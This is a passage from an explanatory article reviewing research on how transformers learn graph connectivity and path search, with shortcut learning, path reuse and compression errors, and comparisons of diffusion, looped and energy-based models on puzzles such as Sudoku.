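Two layers never add v10 to the record. The method finds a path for 54 of the chain's 55 pairs of nodes, missing only v0 and v10.

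Ye and colleagues prove that L layers are enough for every graph with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ. (For a graph in several pieces, they use the largest diameter of any piece.) They also prove that if none of its weights are negative, the network fails on some graph with a diameter of 3ᴸ + 1. Networks trained without that restriction behaved as predicted, and were reliable for pairs up to 9 edges apart with two layers and up to 27 with three. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

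The longest path in a chain of ten nodes has nine edges, which is short enough for the networks to handle, so path length does not explain why they failed on the two-chain graphs.

### Counting edges instead of following them

The weights of the trained networks split approximately into two parts. One part combines only records that share a node, as in the method described above. The other computes totals over the whole graph, regardless of which nodes are joined, and in effect gives a high score to any two nodes that both have many edges.

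This shortcut often works on random graphs. In the 20-node training graphs, each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present, so a node had about 1.5 edges on average. Such a graph tends to have one large cluster and some stray nodes, and two nodes with several edges each are probably both in the cluster. But in the two-clique graphs, every node has nine edges, so the shortcut pushes the model towards predicting a connection for all 100 pairs with one node in each clique, none of which are connected.

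In a written edge list, the number of edges at a node is the number of times the list mentions it. Counting a node's edges is therefore the same shortcut that the NLGraph paper suggested text-davinci-003 might use, though the paper's tests only partly supported the idea.

### Which graphs strengthen the shortcut

At the start of training, both parts of the weights grow because both help with the many pairs that are close together. In a one-layer example, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the mix of training graphs determines which part dominates.

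Disconnected graphs weaken the shortcut, because it predicts connections between separate pieces and training penalises these errors. Connected graphs whose diameter exceeds the network's reach strengthen it. The ends of the ten-edge chain, for example, are connected, but a two-layer network cannot detect this by following edges. It can reduce its error on that pair only by raising the score in a way that does not depend on the path, as the shortcut does. The shortcut survives if graphs of this kind make up a large enough share of the training data.

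Ye and colleagues therefore trained only on graphs whose diameter was small enough for the network to handle. In a one-layer network, nearly all of the weight then went to the part that follows edges. Standard two-layer transformers, trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9, solved the two-chain graphs that the same architecture had previously failed on, and did better on two-clique graphs.

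Making the training graphs too easy also caused failures. A one-layer network, which can connect nodes up to 3 edges apart, did best when the training graphs had diameters of up to 3. With a limit of 2, it failed on chains longer than those it was trained on, and with a limit of 4, it had trouble learning the method. A small share of graphs with larger diameters did no harm. The network still solved every two-chain graph as long as the edge-following part made up roughly 90% of its weights.

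This is strong evidence that training data can determine whether a model learns a correct method or a shortcut, because the architecture stayed the same and only the graphs changed. The exact threshold probably doesn't matter for large models. With 32 layers, the formula gives a reach of almost two quadrillion edges, and the simplified network needs internal records that double in length with every layer, which no real model has. The networks also received the graph as a clean table, so they never had to read a list of edges.

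### Learning to search from balanced examples

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers a shuffled list of edges from a directed graph without cycles, along with a start node and a goal, and trained them to name the next node on a path to the goal. The task is equivalent to a simple kind of proof. In one example, the facts are that mammals have fur, animals with fur shed, mammals are warm-blooded, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. To prove that the mammal Alice can shiver, the model must look two steps ahead and choose "warm-blooded" instead of "has fur".

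Random graphs rarely require more than one or two steps of lookahead, and longer searches become exponentially rarer. A network trained on such graphs learned little about long searches and did badly when the goal was, for instance, five steps away. Saparov and colleagues also built a balanced set of training graphs, in which every amount of lookahead was equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't help. After 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes, a six-layer network was almost perfect on all the kinds of graph they tested.

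Another network, trained on star-shaped graphs like those in the path-star task, learned to search them and did reasonably well on the balanced graphs. These stars varied in the number and length of their arms, one of the changes that also helped in Frydenlund's experiments.

To work out what the balanced network had learned, the researchers altered individual attention weights and parts of the input and recorded which changes affected the answer. In almost all examples, the network kept a set of reachable nodes for every node and merged overlapping sets from layer to layer, much as in path doubling. Many merges joined smaller sets than they could have, which may explain why a network trained on up to 12 steps of lookahead could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more.

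Larger graphs made this method much harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, training each network on 236 million examples. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. The number of layers can't be the reason, since eight layers that each double the search distance can cover 256 edges, and the graphs had only a few dozen nodes. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, the researchers also found no relation between a network's size and the amount of training it needed to solve the task.

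Writing out the steps helped only partly. In one version, the network had to continue a written depth-first search. In another, it first selected a visited node with an unvisited neighbour and then named the neighbour. A fixed number of layers is enough for both. Three-layer networks learned the depth-first version at every graph size tested, but had more difficulty as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned it from fewer examples but used more computation in total. These networks had to learn every layer, whereas the searcher of Ma and Sojoudi starts with a ready-made first layer.

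Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training will not teach future transformers to search, though they say that much larger models, or training that moves from easy to hard graphs, might change this. They trained tiny networks on this task alone. The strongest models of 2026 score high on the GraphWalks searches, so the conclusion is too pessimistic for large models that write out their steps. It may still hold for searches done in a single pass, because there is much less evidence that large models do well on those.

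### Graphs stored in the weights

All the networks discussed so far received a new graph with every question. If the graph is always the same, a network can store it in its weights, and the network's success then depends on the kind of graph.

Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer transformers on one fixed directed graph at a time. Given only a pair of nodes, the network had to answer whether a path leads from one to the other. The networks trained on most pairs and were tested on held-out ones. On two-dimensional grids, where every edge leads either right or up, they were nearly perfect. On ten separate chains, accuracy was about 60% with 50 nodes in total, 80% with 100 and close to 100% with 200 or more. The correct answer to most test questions is no, so the lower scores may be no better than always answering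 no. Larger networks did better on grids but not on chains.

Roy and Saparov explain the difference with coordinates. In a grid, a path leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases, so there is a path from (1, 1) to (3, 2) but not from (3, 1) to (1, 3). A network that learns the coordinates can answer every question with one comparison. Roy and Saparov argue that separate chains have no such simple arrangement.

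Two coordinates are enough for any number of chains. For example, A→B→C can go at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and D→E→F at (3, −3), (4, −2) and (5, −1). Between the two chains, one coordinate always rises while the other falls, so the same rule gives the right answer for every pair. A third chain can start at (6, −6).

The amount of data is a more convincing explanation, which Roy and Saparov also mention. A 10 by 10 grid contains 2,925 connected pairs, meaning pairs with a path from the first node to the second. Ten chains with the same 100 nodes in total contain 450. With 50 nodes in total, ten chains contain only 100 connected pairs, and some of those are held out for testing. With 800 nodes, they contain 31,600. The networks probably had too few connected pairs to work out the order of the nodes in short chains.

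Networks can also find paths in much larger memorised graphs, as they did in the fixed path-star graphs of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, where nodes on the same arm had similar representations. The researchers call this geometric memory and contrast it with a lookup table, which records only which nodes are neighbours. With only a lookup table, a network would have to look up the previous node up to ten times in a row, which is very hard to learn. The networks failed when the researchers froze the representations at their random starting values, which left only the lookup table.

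The lookup table is easier to learn. On tiny graphs, it formed after two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about a hundred. For large graphs, the training data also had to contain every edge in both directions, because a model that has learned that A leads to B often can't recall that A comes before B. With a little extra training, networks that had seen only single edges later learned to choose the first node accurately for new arms.

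Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found that transformers that memorise a graph do not always represent its nodes in a way that reflects the distances between them. They trained small transformers to name a neighbour of each node in 60-node graphs, and all the networks memorised their graphs almost perfectly. The rank correlation between distances in the representations and distances in the graph was 0.04 for chains and for rings, 0.33 for graphs in which every node has three edges, and 0.63 for "small-world" graphs, which mix local links with a few random long ones. Longer training sequences gave a similar pattern.

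In a directed chain, each node has one successor, and a network can memorise the successors without any notion of order. Small-world graphs leave less room for this. Reddy and colleagues showed that a network can recall every link perfectly and still be unable to work out longer connections. Their results don't contradict the path-star success, because they tested only networks of up to about 1.7 million parameters and did not test path-finding.

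### Remembered links that override the prompt

A graph memorized in training can also cause hallucinations when the prompt contains a different graph. Dai and colleagues trained transformers on prompts that each list part of one fixed graph and ask for a path within that part. Suppose the full graph contains 1→2, 2→3, 1→4 and 4→3, but the prompt lists only 1→2 and 2→3 and asks for a path from 1 to 3. The researchers use the term "path reuse" for an answer like 1→4→3, whose edges are in the full graph but not in the prompt.

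Researchers scored each answer on whether its path exists in the full graph and whether it also obeys the prompt. The first score rose well before the second, so the networks learned the full graph before they learned to use only the edges in the prompt. The gap was larger with less training data, but with enough further training the networks learned to follow the prompt.

A model can reuse a path only if it has memorized the links, so path reuse is most likely to matter when a prompt changes something familiar, such as a map with a closed road or a family tree with invented relationships.

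*Graph for LLM (3)* (2026), a blog post by the work's first author, suggests that large graphs may be hard for models partly because random sampling covers less of the full graph as it grows. That may be true of these experiments, but it is a weaker explanation for the difficulty that Saparov and colleagues found in their networks, which were trained on hundreds of millions of unrelated graphs rather than samples from one fixed graph.

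### Steps that disappear late in training

The second mechanism, path compression, appears when the model has to answer from memory. The prompt names only a start and an end, and the model must write a path between them through the graph it has memorised. In the blog post's example, a pigeon is friends with a kestrel and the kestrel eats a dove. The model could compress these two true links into one false link, that the pigeon eats the dove.

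Dai and colleagues used graphs of 1,000 nodes divided into groups, with many edges within groups and few between them. They trained the networks on 90% of the paths and tested them on the rest. A path counted as correct only if every edge in it existed in the graph. The table gives the percentage of correct paths after 1, 7 and 49 passes through the training data.

| Number of groups | Chance of an edge within / between groups | 1 pass | 7 passes | 49 passes |
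|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% / 1% | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 50 | 60% / 1% | 96.7 | 97.8 | 89.8 |
| 100 | 10% / 2% | 96.2 | 97.0 | 83.1 |

Accuracy fell with longer training, most of all on graphs with many groups. The most common error was a jump to a node three edges away. These jumps tended to skip nodes with few outgoing edges and land on nodes with many, so the models often left out the bridges between groups. Adding layers did not prevent the decline, which also occurred in three other transformer designs.

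The proposed explanation is that a network learns which nodes tend to follow one another in its training paths, and not only which are adjacent. In the simplest version, the probability of writing node y after node x is a weighted average

P(y | x) = λ₁ × (chance of reaching y in one random step) + λ₂ × (chance of reaching y in two)

Suppose x leads to three nodes, and each of these leads only to u. With λ₁ = 0.7 and λ₂ = 0.3, each true neighbour gets a probability of 0.7 × 1/3, or about 0.23. Node u gets 0.3, because every two-step walk ends there. So u is the most probable next node, although x has no edge to it. If each of the three nodes had many outgoing edges, u would get much less, which agrees with the finding that models mostly skip nodes with few edges. The weighted average is an assumption, and the researchers did not measure it inside the networks.

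The same decline appeared in ordinary prose. Dai and colleagues had Gemini write 80-word stories about chains of people from a 500-node network of friends, colleagues and other relations, and trained new transformers on the stories. The models included the most intermediate people early in training and skipped more of them later, although their next-token predictions did not get worse. A low training loss therefore does not prove that a model tracks the links correctly.

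Further training can undo some of the damage. The researchers continued training networks on a smaller set of paths after 1, 3 and 6 passes, when their accuracy was 85%, 75% and 68%. Training on correct example paths raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points, but the results were unstable, and the most compressed networks sometimes got much worse. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by up to about 30 points and worked consistently, whether or not the new paths overlapped with the old ones.

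The reward in that experiment depended directly on whether the edges in a path existed, so computing it required a complete list of true edges. A prompt that contains a graph gives that list, but nobody has one for everything a model has memorised. Developers who reward only the final answer would miss some of these errors, because a model can use a false edge in its chain of thought and still answer correctly, as several did in the colouring experiments.

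## Models that revise a whole answer

If writing from left to right causes language models' errors on graphs and puzzles, models that build their answers in another way should avoid them. Masked diffusion models fill in an answer in any order. Looped reasoners update an internal state many times before they answer, and energy-based models score a candidate answer and change it step by step to improve the score. All three do very well on puzzles such as Sudoku. But they differ from ordinary language models in how much computation they do and what they train on, so their success alone doesn't show that writing from left to right causes the errors.

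### Filling in an answer in any order

A masked diffusion model learns from complete examples with a random share of the tokens hidden. It predicts the hidden tokens from all the visible ones, including those that come later in the text. If it is given the path s, d, e, f with d and e hidden, it can use both s and f to recover them. To produce an answer, the model starts with every position hidden and predicts a token for each. A program keeps some of these predictions, and the model runs again on the partly filled answer. This repeats until nothing is hidden.

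The basic version's only advantage over autoregressive generation is that it can choose the order in which it fills in tokens. It can't change a token afterwards, so a wrong entry is just as permanent. Larger diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream often hide doubtful tokens again and replace them, as Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*.

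In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) measured how much that choice matters on Sudoku, where every row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid must contain each digit once. They used one trained network and changed only the rule for choosing the next cell. If the network gives one cell a 50% chance of being 3 and a 48% chance of being 7, and another cell a 45% chance of being 5 and at most 10% for any other digit, the two rules pick different cells. A rule that picks the cell with the highest single probability fills the first cell, where 3 and 7 are almost equally likely. A rule that picks the cell with the largest gap between its two likeliest digits fills the second, where 5 is much likelier than any other digit.

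The 6-million-parameter network solved 7% of the puzzles when it filled cells in random order, 19% with the highest-probability rule and 89% with the gap rule. The table compares it with autoregressive models of 42 million parameters by the percentage of puzzles solved. Some of these models learned from solutions written in the order a solver program fills the cells, and others had no information about a good order. The harder Sudokus need trial and error or strategies that the training puzzles did not require. Zebra puzzles involve using clues to match people with attributes, and the diffusion model for these has 19 million parameters.

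| Puzzle | Autoregressive, no order information | Autoregressive, solver's order | Diffusion, random order | Diffusion, gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 9.7 | 87.2 | 6.9 | 89.5 |
| Harder Sudoku | not reported | 32.6 | 3.6 | 49.9 |
| Zebra | 80.3 | 91.2 | 76.9 | 98.3 |

The autoregressive model improved from 10% to 87% on Sudoku while still writing one token at a time. This is evidence against the claim by the company Logical Intelligence that Sudoku failures come from an inherent limitation of autoregressive models. These models fail when they have to write a cell before the cells that determine it, much as they fail at the first node of a path-star graph. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Zebra puzzles, where the model solved 91% after training in a solver's order, 79% after training in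 a fixed order and almost none after training in a random order.

A model can do better with a solving order it has learned than with a human one. In *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026), a diffusion model with a billion parameters solved 77% of Sudokus with a human solving order and 92% with an order it had learned.

Other comparisons also favour diffusion. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a 6-million-parameter variant solves 94% of the ordinary Sudokus and 72% of the hard ones, against 87% and 33% for the 42-million-parameter autoregressive model. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) reports 100% for diffusion against 21% for autoregression on Sudoku, and 92% against 46% on Countdown. It also reports that diffusion did better on satisfiability problems, especially those with many variables. Kim and colleagues think the Sudokus in that paper were much easier than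 their own, because a similar model with the highest-probability rule solved all of the paper's puzzles.

Wang and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models with the same number of parameters on the path-star task, using five arms of five nodes. The autoregressive model stayed at about 20% accuracy, the rate for guessing, while the diffusion model came close to 100%, although some of its training runs stalled. In a successful run of one diffusion variant, the model filled in both ends of the path and then worked back from the target one edge at a time, the same reversed order that had made the task easy for autoregressive models in 2024. In a failed run, the model worked forwards and guessed. A diffusion model made to write short blocks of the answer from left to right did about as badly as the autoregressive one, but blocks of a single token restored perfect accuracy.

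The diffusion model solved nearly every Sudoku puzzle, while the autoregressive model solved none. The autoregressive model did better on a task that required inferring a linear rule from 20 numerical examples and applying it to new inputs. Its error fell almost to zero, while the standard diffusion model trained unstably and failed on the largest version of the task.

Flexible order also makes training harder. An autoregressive model learns one prediction for each position in a text, but a diffusion model has to learn predictions for every possible pattern of gaps, and the number of patterns doubles with each added token. Kim and colleagues show that, if a prediction from statistical physics holds, some of these gap-filling problems have no fast algorithm. They also found that a model trained on ordinary text in a random order predicts that text less well than one trained from left to right.

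Large general-purpose models show a smaller advantage for diffusion. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two of them on 150 random Sudokus without extra training. LLaDA-flash, a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters, scored 78, and the autoregressive Qwen3-80B-next scored 63, but the two models differ in much more than generation order. In *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the smaller LLaDA-8B-Instruct scored only 6% to 28%, depending on the length allowed for the answer. At the longest length, reinforcement learning on Sudoku raised its accuracy from 26% to 96%. Removing left-to-right generation is therefore not enough to make a general model good at Sudoku.

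### Updating one state many times

A looped reasoner applies the same few layers repeatedly to an internal state and computes its answer from that state. The Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in *Less is More* (2025), keeps a draft answer y and a working state z. In each cycle, it updates z six times using the puzzle, y and z, then updates y once using y and z. Three cycles, or 21 passes through a two-layer network, make up one segment.

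The model can run 16 segments on a puzzle, or 672 layers. A 32-layer language model also runs 672 layers to write 21 tokens, but the looped model carries its whole state from pass to pass, not just one token. Training compares y with the correct solution after every segment, and the next segment starts from the model's own state. The model is therefore trained to continue from its own mistakes, which teacher forcing does not allow.

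The Tiny Recursive Model's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model from the Singapore company Sapient, uses a fast and a slow network, a design the company justified by comparing it to the brain. The standard test for these models is Sudoku-Extreme, which has 1,000 very hard training puzzles, each with 1,000 altered copies, and 422,786 test puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved 55.0% of the test puzzles and the Tiny Recursive Model 87.4%.

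Sapient reported that the language models o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 all scored 0% on the same test. Sapient was promoting its own model, and the comparison dates from June 2025, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

Independent researchers have questioned why Sapient's model works. *Less is More* criticises the company for relying on biological arguments without testing which parts of the model matter. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) found that the fast network alone did about as well as the full design. Merging the Tiny Recursive Model's two states into one reduced its accuracy from 87.4% to 71.9%, but Glass and colleagues then built a single-state version that beat their own best run of the original by 3.8 percentage points. Part of its state changes slowly, and the model reads its answer only from that part, which they argue prevents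 it from memorising the training puzzles.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples, ran its own tests of Sapient's model. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on hidden tasks, compared with the 41% Sapient had reported on public ones. The two sets are not equally difficult, so the drop doesn't prove overfitting. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, came within about 5 points of Sapient's model.

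Repetition made more difference. Letting the model refine its answer once added 13 points, and going from one loop to eight doubled the score. A model trained with 16 loops but run with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one, so much of this benefit came during training. The tests also showed that the model is severely limited. It works only on puzzles whose identification numbers it saw in training, because it receives those numbers instead of the puzzles' examples.

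Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the same model sometimes fails on a Sudoku with one empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it kept a stable answer only about 75% of the time. On hard ones, its error usually stayed level for many segments and then suddenly dropped to zero, or its state settled on a wrong answer. A settled state is a fixed point, like a consistent set of truth values in x = F(x), but it can be wrong because the model has learned F.

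Ren and Liu therefore describe the model as guessing. Adding partly solved puzzles to its training raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 59.9% and removed the failures on easy puzzles. With more guesses from altered inputs and several versions of the network, it reached 96.9%.

### Scoring candidates with an energy function

An energy function gives each candidate a number, which is lower for better candidates. For graph colouring, a person can write the function by hand. *Blocked Gibbs meets Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses

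E(X) = Σᵥ (1 − Σₖ Xᵥₖ)² + Σ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ Σₖ XᵤₖXᵥₖ

where Xᵥₖ is 1 if node v has colour k and 0 otherwise, and (u,v) runs over the edges. The left part penalises any node that does not have exactly one colour, and the right part adds 1 for every edge whose ends share a colour.

In the four-node colouring example, every pair of nodes except 2 and 3 has an edge. Colouring nodes 0 to 3 red, green, blue and blue gives an energy of 0. If node 3 is red instead, the energy is 1, because the edge between 0 and 3 joins two red nodes. If the solver wrongly adds an edge between 2 and 3 to the sum, no three-colouring reaches 0, so scoring whole candidates does not protect against a misread graph.

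Advocates of energy-based models value this additive structure. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a network that learns the energy of a single constraint, such as one row of a chessboard that must hold one queen, or one edge whose ends need different colours. Adding up copies of that energy gives a score for a full board or a larger graph. The paper also describes IRED, which solves harder Sudokus and plans paths in larger graphs than those it trained on. Yann LeCun, who popularised the argument about compounding errors, co-wrote a 2006 tutorial on energy-based learning.

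The model in Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), *Energy-Based Reasoners*, combines energy with looping. Its learned energy scores an internal state z for a puzzle x, and a separate step decodes the answer from z. It follows three rules:

- **Update.** The state moves in the direction in which the energy falls fastest: zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − α∇E(zₜ; x), where α is the step size. The model also adds a little random noise before each step and rescales the state afterwards.
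- **Stopping.** The run ends when the slope of the energy falls below a threshold, or after a maximum number of steps.
- **Selection.** The model runs several times from different random states and keeps the answer with the lowest energy.

If the state is a single number z, with E(z) = z² and α = 0.25, a run that starts at 4 moves to 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. The slope is 2z, so with a slope threshold of 0.2 the run stops once z is below 0.1.

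The next table compares single runs with those of the Tiny Recursive Model, whose figures Chen and colleagues took from earlier papers. In N-Queens, the model must complete a partly filled board so that no queen attacks another. For colouring, the table gives the total number of edges whose ends have the same colour, across 255 graphs with 8 nodes or 192 graphs with 10.

| Task | Parameters of the energy model | Energy model | Tiny Recursive Model |
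|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 1.8 million | 99.4% | 87.4% |
| 30×30 mazes | 1.8 million | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| N-Queens, 8×8 | 7.1 million | 100% | 66.8% |
| N-Queens, 10×10 | 7.1 million | 99.5% | 17.5% |
| Colouring, 8 nodes | 7.1 million | 0 conflicts | 109 conflicts |
| Colouring, 10 nodes | 7.1 million | 0 conflicts | 171 conflicts |

Choosing the best of five runs raised the model's Sudoku score to 99.9%. The model needed up to 345 times less computation than a rival that reached 99.8% by drawing 128 candidates. Its maze score understates its ability because the benchmark accepts only one labelled route, and it solved 94% of the mazes when any shortest route counted as correct. The model also finds varied answers. On 10×10 N-Queens, 20 runs found 92% of the different solutions they could have found, compared with 57.5% for the best earlier model.

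The colouring result is not comparable with the reasoning models' errors in Heyman and Zylberberg's experiments. Those models' main mistake was calling solvable problems impossible. The energy model never has to determine whether a problem is impossible, because every graph in its test has a valid three-colouring.

### Order, repetition or training

Kim and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of order most cleanly, because the same network's accuracy rose from 7% to 89%. Repetition can also help when the order is fixed. In *Looped Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) forced a one-layer diffusion model to fill in Sudokus from left to right, and it solved 10.9% of them. A looped version that applied its layer only once solved 10.6%. On an example puzzle, the looped version made 24 errors with one loop, 7 with two and none with three.

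*Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) found that extra loops can partly replace extra filling steps on Sudoku. The energy model also improves with repetition, from 92.0% after 8 segments to 99.4% after 64, even though it was trained with at most four.

Descent on the energy function helps this small network, but it is less clear how much, and other designs solve the puzzles too. Chen and colleagues tested a version trained on one attempt per puzzle instead of the better of two. Its accuracy fell from 98.96% to 60.05% when they replaced the descent with a directly learned update, but they kept the rest of the set-up, which was designed for energy descent. Larger looped models with learned updates do much better than 60%, and Glass and colleagues cite a looped diffusion model that reaches 99.90%.

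The training method matters just as much. The energy model is trained with a term that rewards the state for settling only when the answer is correct, and without it accuracy fell to 45.32%. On 8×8 N-Queens, the model solved 65% of the boards with basic training, 72% when each update used the better of two attempts, and all of them when training also compared each attempt with the nearest known solution.

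Mazes needed a different energy formula because, after training, the one used elsewhere gave longer detours a lower energy than shorter paths. An energy function learned from examples can therefore rely on a misleading pattern, just as a next-token predictor can.

Chen and colleagues train a separate network for each puzzle type and size, with a fixed input format. A general language model receives the puzzle in words and can write a solver program, or a long chain of thought in which it fills cells in any order and returns to earlier ones. The autoregressive models in these comparisons were small networks that could do neither, though some filled cells in an order taken from a solver. Chen and colleagues have tested their method only on structured puzzles, and leave open whether it would work in larger models or for reasoning in language.
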